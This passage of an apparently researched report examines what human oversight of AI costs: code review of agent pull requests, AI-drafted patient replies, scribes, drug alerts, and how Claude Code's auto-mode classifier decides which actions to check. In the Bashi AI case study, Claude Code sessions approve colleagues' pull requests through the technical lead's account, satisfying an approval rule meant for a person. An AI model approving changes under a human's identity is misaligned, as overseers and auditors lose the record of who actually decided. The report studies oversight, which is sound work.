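Most of the difference is in the wait before review starts. Once review began, changes that agents opened took about 50% longer than developers' unassisted work, while AI-assisted changes took about 23% less time despite being the largest. People often merge these results into the claim that AI-written code waits longer but is reviewed faster. LinearB's download page for the report does this too, giving a wait 4.6 times as long and a review twice as fast, but neither number matches the report's own table.

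Developers merged 84.4% of unassisted pull requests within 30 days, but only 32.7% of those that agents opened. LinearB's review time ends with the merge, so the 6.4 hours appears to leave out most of the agents' pull requests. Reviewers may have spent a long time on the unmerged ones or never opened them. LinearB's *AI in software development* describes these relationships as correlational, and suggests that agents often get low-priority tasks and that nobody clearly owns the result. Ownership also mattered to the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed. Their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether a person had explained it, tested it and would answer for it afterwards.

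Faros and LinearB both find that reviews start later when AI is involved. Their findings on how long the review itself takes seem to conflict, but both could be true. If AI-written code slowed the review of all of a team's changes, Faros would record much longer reviews, while LinearB might find little difference between AI-assisted changes and the rest.

### Public repositories

Results from public GitHub projects, which anyone can study, look quite different. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them (61%). Of the other 12,975, AI alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in 4,034. People therefore took part in a recorded review of only 16% of the agents' pull requests.

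Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 2,896 of 9,616 agent-written changes (30%) and 1,718 of 5,574 human-written ones (31%), so the figure above is weak evidence that people neglect code because AI wrote it. Their comments did differ. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written changes.

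Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review because they could not distinguish them from neglect. He and colleagues recorded a fall in human review from 89% to 68% over the whole AI rollout at the company with the doubling target. Under Duma and colleagues' rule, it would have fallen from 39% to 21%. The rule lowers the early 2025 figure by 50 percentage points, more than twice the recorded fall. Figures on "unreviewed" code are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat silent approvals the same way.

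Agent-written changes also merge quickly in public projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests had merged within six minutes of being opened. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for those that drew a review or comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' changes merged several times faster than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' changes also merged faster on average in Python projects, but the difference was negligible.

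### Why the records disagree

AI-written changes took longer than others at the company that He and colleagues studied, but less time in most of the public data. Both results can be right, partly because the studies timed different things. The company's 20% figure measures time from the first human review, so it leaves out changes that no person reviewed. The public figures measure time from the opening of the pull request and include changes that merged without review. The company's records show both patterns, since changes that bypassed careful review moved quickly while the rest stayed slow.

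Public projects also differ in who can merge a change. A developer who runs an agent on their own project can often merge its work without anyone else's approval. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests had no examiner except the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with an equivalent share of 21.5% for human pull requests. That developer may have checked the code before opening the pull request, so a merge after six minutes doesn't prove that nobody looked. Such a check is human review of an AI's output, but it doesn't give a company the independent second opinion that its approval rules may require.

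Who has the power to merge can also explain why so few of some agents' changes are merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin, an agent that opens its own. People merged 41% of the agent changes and 80% of the human ones. Among changes that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. In one repository, only 17 of 162 human pull requests had such an approval, but 152 were merged, mostly by their own authors. Of the 97 agent pull requests there that lacked such an approval, eight were merged. Some of the gap that LinearB found between agents and developers may therefore exist because agent changes have no owner to get them merged, not because the code is worse.

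The public studies are also difficult to compare with company records because they usually identify AI-written code by traces that an agent leaves, such as a branch name. If a developer used AI but submitted the change normally, the studies may count it as human work. At the company, the AI label covered about 90% of pull requests by the end.

Much of the public data is from 2025, and habits have changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. They warn that some of their results reverse depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer.

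### Reading time and waiting time

None of these records measures how long reviewers spent reading. Suppose a developer opens a pull request at 10 a.m. A colleague gets to it at 3 p.m., reads for 15 minutes and asks for a correction. The developer makes it the next morning, and the colleague spends five more minutes on the request and approves it at 11 a.m. The records would show a five-hour wait and a 20-hour review, but the colleague worked for 20 minutes. If the colleague had spent twice as long, the recorded review would have been less than 2% longer.

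A 20% increase in recorded review time is therefore unlikely to come mainly from closer reading. Faros argues that reviews take longer because reviewers are working harder on poor code, but the changes could just as well be spending more time waiting for a busy person to return to them. For the same reason, the shorter reviews in LinearB's data don't prove that reviewers skimmed the AI-assisted changes.

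The company studied by He and colleagues can't work out the labour cost of code review without knowing how long reviews take. If a commented review takes 20 minutes and a silent approval takes three (both invented figures), the numbers in the earlier table imply that the average reviewer there spent about 25% more time reviewing in 2026 than in early 2025, even though pull requests per reviewer had doubled. If silent approvals took as long as commented reviews, the increase would be nearly 60%.

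Changes can wait longer for review even as reviewers put less effort into it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

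Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving agents' work as their backlog grew. As evidence, they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and that approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects. But they didn't measure code quality. Reviewers may have written fewer comments because the code was better, either because the agents had improved or because reviewers had learned which tasks to give them. The result is also consistent with the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found, because people could be reviewing more of the agents' changes while writing less about each one.

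How much productivity is lost waiting for review depends on what the developer does in the meantime. A developer with an AI agent can easily start something else, and Faros AI found that developers worked on 67% more pull requests per day when AI use was high. This avoids idle hours, but the developer must recall the details of the original change when the review arrives, perhaps a day later. Faros also found 26% more tasks that were marked as in progress but had no activity for a week.

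## Case reports of approvals given without examination

Company records can show that half of all pull requests got a silent approval, but not whether anyone read the code first. Case reports cover far fewer organisations in more detail. They draw on agents' session logs, internal documents, interviews and court filings to find out what, if anything, the approver checked, though this evidence is sometimes inconclusive.

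### A startup whose agents approved changes

Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, builds software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. SOC 2 calls for companies to authorise, test and approve software changes. As evidence that it did this, Bashi AI chose a rule that a pull request could enter the main version of the code only after a required automated test had passed and someone other than the author had approved it. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to review each change.

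In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Manji, the company's technical lead, compared this rule with GitHub's records for July to October 2026. Enforcement lapsed at times in the early weeks and never covered intermediate branches of the code. But from 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, met the rule.

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once to write, review and merge code. They mostly used Manji's GitHub account because no agent had its own. When an engineer opened a pull request, one of these sessions reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and approved it. GitHub recorded the approval as Manji's, which satisfied the rule that the technical lead must approve.

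| Source of the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, used by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account, used by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, an agent had also worked on the change.

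In those 71 cases, Manji had made some of the decisions and told a session to pass them on, but had left others to the session, and kept no record of which were which. Suppose Manji reads one change, decides it is fine and asks a session to approve it. Another session then reviews a different change, finds nothing wrong and approves it while Manji is asleep. GitHub records both approvals the same way, with the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. The session logs also show that an agent sent the command, but not whether Manji had read the code. The 27% is therefore the share of merges for which nobody can establish who decided, and the share that Manji rubber-stamped could be much lower.

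The other 192 merges may not have been examined any more closely. Manji had no session logs from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

Agents submitted all 88 approvals given from Manji's account on colleagues' work since 28 September. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product. Manji expects the auditor to test changes there and to take these approvals as the technical lead's own. Manji plans to disclose the practice, and no auditor has yet assessed it.

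### What the engineers examined

Manji also asked the two engineers how they reviewed agents' work. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, and one answered 3 and the other 4. The first leaves line-by-line reading to review agents and automated tests, then reads the agents' findings and decides whether to block the change. The second checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for needless complexity. Manji is their manager and could easily tell who had said what, so they may have answered tactfully.

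Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. The first engineer ran one test five times, and it failed three times even though the automated checks had passed. The change's author fixed the fault before the merge. The second engineer said that reading the changed lines on their own added little.

The rule also produced review requests with almost nothing to examine. GitHub cancelled an approval whenever the code changed afterwards, which happened on a quarter of pull requests after 28 September. In 29 of 106 cancellations, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with the main code. The first engineer described re-approving unchanged work as "close to zero effort". Such requests take little time to read, but they still interrupt the reviewer and may encourage a habit of approving without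 looking.

On 16 October, the first engineer examined two agent-built changes and approved them on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub's approval button had no way to record the condition, so both counted as ordinary approvals, and the changes went into the main code without the fix.

The records give little evidence of how these approvals affected productivity. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour before 28 September to 21.7 hours afterwards, while merges per week nearly tripled. Other changes may have contributed to the longer merge time, because the company also started merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and had one week with a large backlog. The interval also includes time spent finishing the code, and nobody logged the hours spent reviewing. On days when an engineer approved anything,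 the median was 6.5 approvals. If each had taken 20 minutes (an invented figure), reviewing would have taken that engineer a little over two hours.

The case also doesn't show that the burden of reviewing led Manji to delegate approvals. Manji describes the arrangement as the intended workflow, not as a response to overload. The rule probably increased human review overall. Before 28 September, 32% of merges had an approval from someone other than the author. While the rule was enforced, the engineers' accounts alone approved 73%.

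### Cigna's bulk denials

A better-known case involves much simpler automation at the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks the treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, a Cigna doctor must sign the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

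PxDx is a rule-based algorithm that doesn't learn from data, so the case is evidence about how people sign off on automated decisions, but not about how accurate or persuasive modern AI is.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time for both months. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

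Cost was a large part of the reason, according to former executives. Having a nurse and then a doctor examine a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test had been less expensive than denying it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. The usual review would probably have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if doctors spent almost no time on each one. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

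This links cost to the lack of examination much more directly than anything in the Bashi AI case, but it isn't an example of approval fatigue. According to the former executives, Cigna designed the step to be quick; its doctors hadn't started out reading the files carefully and then given up as claims accumulated. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

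Some of the denials were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. One reversal isn't enough to estimate the error rate, and appeals would be a poor way to measure it because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

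### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna rejects this account. It says that PxDx uses simple sorting technology, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that a provider who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although matching codes against a fixed list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

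In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarised their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. Nobody could read all of that in 1.2 seconds, so either the figure is wrong or the reviews were much less thorough than Cigna describes.

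A reasonable argument for the design is that if experts have carefully worked out which diagnoses justify a test, a doctor may have little to add each time the codes don't match. But a patient's file can contain a good reason for the test that the code doesn't capture, and a doctor who never opens the file won't find it, however long they spend on the codes.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director, one of the insurer's doctors, would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx because a medical director signed every denial. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the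 button".

The ruling did not establish what the doctors did, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. It found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs had never had their claims processed by PxDx, so only the other three could challenge its use. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) and under California's unfair competition law went ahead.

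By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the suit can cover other patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

The facts are even less settled in a suit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, involving a predictive algorithm called nH Predict. Ziegler (2026) recounts in *AI-Generated Denials* that one plaintiff could not eat, talk or walk when the company found further rehabilitation "not medically necessary". She claims that no person made that judgment. A UnitedHealth spokesman told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the company doesn't use AI for "adverse coverage decisions".

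The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts that presented this as a 90% error rate. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm, which may eventually show how much its reviewers examined.

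### Volume, a click and no record of reading

Bashi AI and Cigna both had many decisions to make and few people to make them. At both companies, an approval or signature was enough in practice to satisfy the rule, and neither company's published records show what the reviewer read. It is unclear who made the decisions at Bashi AI. At Cigna, a named doctor signed each denial, but the two sides disagree about what that doctor examined.

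Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. An auditor could then confirm that a person had clicked, but not that the person had read anything, as the dispute over Cigna's signed denials shows.

These cases can't show how common the problem is. They are known because Manji happened to have the agents' logs and published an analysis of them, and because reporters obtained Cigna's internal records. Companies whose reviewers read everything rarely make the news, and rubber-stamping may go unnoticed elsewhere because the approval records look ordinary. Bashi AI's 27% and Cigna's 1.2 seconds therefore can't be assumed to hold for other companies.

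The cases are also weak evidence that a heavy workload causes reviewers to approve requests without examining them. Skipping a check can be rational when the reviewer gains too little from it, as the economic models show, but people may also skip checks because they trust the software or because their employer rewards speed. A company could test the effect of workload by randomly giving some reviewers fewer requests and planting known errors in everyone's work. If those reviewers caught a larger share of the errors, workload would be at least part of the cause.

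### Proving that someone looked

In November 2026, Colorado adopted rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state will presume that an AI's score for a job applicant materially influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it before or during that decision. An employer who disagrees will need more evidence than a click of approval, such as what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to reject the AI's recommendation.

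Collecting that evidence makes oversight take longer. If a recruiter screens 60 applicants a day and spends two minutes writing a note about each, the notes take two hours. Ticking a box marked "I have read the full application" would take a second, but the recruiter could do it without reading the application.

Written comments are also becoming less reliable as evidence that someone examined the work. One Bashi AI engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Review agents draft such reviews, and the engineer says a person checks the findings before posting them. He and colleagues, who studied company records, would have counted these eight as reviews with comments, not silent approvals. A specific result, such as a test that failed in three of five runs, is more convincing because someone else can repeat the test.

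## Records from hospitals, where checking time is logged

Colorado's employers will need evidence of how long a recruiter spent on an application. Hospitals already collect similar data. Clinicians write notes, prescribe drugs and answer patients in an electronic health record, software that logs the time of each action. Researchers can therefore calculate how many seconds a doctor took to start a reply after opening a message, and how many more to send it.

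The log records how long a message was open, including time when nobody was paying attention to it. If someone takes a phone call with a message open, the call counts as reading time. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, dealt with this by dropping messages that took more than ten minutes to read or six minutes to answer, about 4% in each case. This may also have removed some unusually careful reviews.

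### AI-drafted replies to patients

Epic, which makes health record software, offers a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, then starts from the draft or from a blank reply. Hospitals require the clinician to check the draft before sending it.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied an early version at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Of 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 were randomly chosen to get the drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who hadn't volunteered, never got them. Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that estimate is uncertain (95% interval from a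 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise).

Before the drafts arrived, the median physician in the group that got them first spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying. At that pace, the drafts added about six seconds of reading and saved perhaps four seconds of writing. The six seconds is close to the extra time that oversight takes, because the comparison is with physicians who had no draft to read. For someone who answers 20 messages a day, it adds up to about two minutes. That is a small addition, but drafts can't save much time on replies that take only 70 seconds to write.

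One of the drafts shows why physicians have to read them. A patient mentioned elbow pain, and the AI suggested considering an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about the patient's knee, and wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found a similar trade at a Dutch university hospital in 2024, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks.

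| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median writing time | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping under 10% of its wording | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more seconds reading than those who started from a blank page. The difference in total time wasn't statistically significant. In a third of all replies, the clinician opened the draft and then discarded nearly all of it, though some may have clicked on it by mistake.

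This study had no comparison group without AI. Clinicians who chose a blank page had already been shown the draft, so they may have spent part of their 34 seconds reading and rejecting it. Clinicians also chose which messages to use the draft for. Replies that kept the draft had a median of 54 words, against 34 for those started from a blank page, so clinicians produced more text in the same time. That is a gain only if patients wanted longer replies.

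Other pilots found little or no time saved. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* compared Stanford clinicians before and during a five-week pilot in which they used AI drafts for 20% of replies. Their reading and writing times didn't change, but they reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, cites a longer pilot that saved an average of 13 seconds per response, with 23 seconds saved for support staff and three for clinicians. That difference would make sense if support staff handle the simpler messages.

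The largest study covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical center, before and after the hospital introduced Epic's AI drafting tool in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the tool arrived, but 29.5% less when the clinician used a draft. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) led with the second result.

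Neither number isolates the tool's effect. Clinicians probably use drafts for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The 8.6% comes from an observational study of one institution while message volume was rising. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that patients in the United States wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. As with code review, the wait time doesn't show how long anyone spent checking. The study found no overall reduction in after-hours work.

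The time spent on edits depends on what needs fixing. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, by Poursoltan and colleagues, found that edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so common (cited in Xi, 2026). Most of the scheduling edits are presumably rework, and a tool that could see the clinic's calendar might avoid them.

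Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) goes further and suggests that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and found that AI answers often differed from what clinicians would have written. But they didn't time clinicians at work, so their suggestion about editing time is a reasonable guess.

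Better models should reduce the editing that drafts need. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower is better, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the results from 2023 and 2024 probably overstate how much rewriting a current draft needs, though they may not overstate the time spent reading it.

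### AI note-taking

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Randomised trials have compared scribes with ordinary note-taking. These trials measure the writing time saved minus the checking time added, and can't isolate the checking time without another group of clinicians who sign the AI's drafts unread.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third of them could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use a rival product, Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Nabla reduced time spent per note by 9.5% compared with usual care (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

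The trade magazine 24x7 reports that physicians using Nabla's scribe went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds a note.

That average includes many notes written without the scribe, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving, 73 seconds per patient, but the study wasn't randomised, and physicians may have used the scribe for patients whose notes were easier to write.

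UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, ran a trial from August 2024 to March 2025 in which clinicians got an AI scribe at randomly assigned times, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe saved 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports 30 minutes, so a hospital that relied on it would expect to save almost 40% more time than the trial found.

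AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests* describes a larger study, without random assignment, that compared 1,809 American doctors who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't. Per eight scheduled clinic hours, adopters' note-taking time fell by 16 minutes relative to the others, but their total time in the records software fell by only 13, so some of the saved time may have gone to other tasks there. According to TechTarget, adopters also saw half a patient more per week, and those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of note-taking. Doctors who expected to benefit were presumably the most likely to adopt a scribe and keep using it.

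These savings would look bigger without a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* cites a study of 3,442 physicians in which note-taking time per visit fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.8 for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users in the same setting. Looking only at users would suggest that the scribe saved 30 seconds, but non-users saved 18 seconds without it. Simulations can overstate the savings even more. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut simulated documentation time by 69%, several times what either trial found.

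All of these field results rely on software logs. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, instead had trained observers time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Total time per patient, including preparation, was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample is small, but the time saved per note is in the same range as in the logged results, which is some evidence that the logs aren't badly wrong.

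### Editing time and the errors that remain

Few studies time the editing itself. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. UCLA's physicians spent 4.5 minutes on an entire note before they got a scribe. If editing took that long in practice, the scribe would have saved them no time. So either the simulated notes were longer, or clinicians edit faster, and perhaps less carefully, on a working day.

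*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* separates the AI's time from the nurse's more clearly. It covers a system in Taiwan that drafts the summary one nurse gives the next at a change of shift. At the hospital used as the baseline, the AI took about 15 seconds per patient, and the nurse took about 101 seconds, or 87% of the total, to review, revise and confirm the draft. A faster model would save at most about 15 seconds per patient there, though a more accurate one might reduce the time spent revising.

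There is much less evidence on the errors that remain in signed notes. Physicians in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies in the scribes' work, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. But physicians can report only the errors they noticed, which they probably corrected. According to Consultant360, note quality did not fall in the UW Health trial.

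*For the record* also cites a finding that human review of dictation transcribed by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review still missed some errors, and omissions in an AI's note may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to remember what the patient said and notice that it isn't there.

AI scribes can also create work for other people. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which clinicians saved a modest amount of time but produced longer notes. A specialist or nurse who later opens the note has more to read, and a log of the writer's time won't include that extra reading.

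### Drug alerts and why doctors override them

Hospitals also have long records of what people do when software warns them too often. Prescribing systems show an alert when a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. The alerts in the following studies came from fixed rules, not from current AI. The roles are also the reverse of those in AI oversight, since the doctor does the work and the software checks it. A doctor who isn't paying attention will tend to override an alert, whereas an inattentive reviewer of an AI draft will tend to accept the draft.

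Override rates are often very high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. Many of these overrides may not have been neglect, because the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). However, choosing a reason from a menu takes only a second, and the study didn't establish whether the doctors did what they said they would.

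Someone has to judge the overrides to tell whether prescribers were inattentive or the alerts were poor. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors and other prescribers overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

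*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found far fewer bad overrides at another large teaching hospital. Doctors there overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations.

The hospital with the higher override rate therefore had the smaller share of overrides judged wrong. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the Harvard sample contained only the heaviest overriders, and a pharmacist might let a questionable decision pass. But if the 3.2% held for every override at the second hospital, and doctors were right to accept the remaining alerts, then doctors who made no mistakes would have overridden 85.4% of alerts instead of 88.2%. An administrator could hardly have told them apart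 from the real doctors by their override rate.

Most of the problem at that hospital was the alerts. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner triggered 49.8% of them. The system also used too long a time window when checking whether drugs overlapped. It didn't use patient data, such as heart test results, that would have shown some warnings to be unnecessary. Fixing those rules would save doctors' time without requiring them to be more careful.

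Some inattention probably remained. At 3.2%, the hospital would have had nearly 1,100 questionable overrides in three years, or about one a day. Nobody varied the number of alerts, so the figures don't show whether doctors missed these because they were tired of false alarms. By having pharmacists check a sample, the hospital learned which alerts to fix and corrected some prescriptions.

Current AI could make better alerts by using more of the patient's record. But a doctor can learn that a particular fixed rule is usually wrong, while an AI's mistakes may be harder to predict. Override rates for fixed-rule alerts therefore shouldn't be used to forecast how people will respond to AI alerts.

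### What carries over to other workplaces

Any office that uses AI to draft short texts could find, as these hospitals did, that the extra time spent reading cancels out the time saved on writing. A company can also copy the hospitals' methods by keeping some staff on the old process for a few weeks, logging reading time separately from writing time, and having an expert judge a sample of the warnings that people dismiss.

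The number of minutes is less applicable to other workplaces. A clinician who checks an AI scribe's note was in the room for the consultation and can compare the draft with memory. A manager who checks an AI's summary of a contract may have to open the contract, which takes much longer. The clinician would also have written and signed the note without AI, so using the scribe doesn't require a second person or create a queue. Sending AI drafts to a separate reviewer takes up that person's time and makes staff wait for the review.

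Clinicians also have unusually strong reasons to check. They are licensed, they sign under their own names, and a patient harmed by a careless note may sue. People with less at stake might read faster and miss more, so a short review time in another workplace could mean that the control is more efficient or that it catches fewer errors. Pharmacists accepted most of the alert overrides they reviewed, but the doctors who made them were trained and knew the drugs and the patient. An employee who dismisses 88% of the warnings from a compliance tool may be right much less often.

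## Automated monitoring: computing cost, delay and false blocks

Drug alerts take up doctors' time because someone has to answer each one. Newer software that monitors AI agents can usually do without that person. It allows an action or blocks it, and in most cases the agent carries on. This saves reviewers' time, but each check still uses computing power and holds up the action, and some checks stop harmless work. For a harmless action, the expected cost is

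cost = q × (C + D + f × B)

Here q is the chance that the software checks the action, C is the computing cost of one check, D is the cost of the delay, f is the chance that the check wrongly blocks the action, and B is the cost of a false block.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode lowers q by not checking actions that seem safe. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, as do actions that match a narrow allow rule. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the developer can see and reverse them in the project's history. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block the action.

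The classifier starts with a fast filter that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far, then answers yes or no with a single token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which AI companies bill). The filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same text again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.

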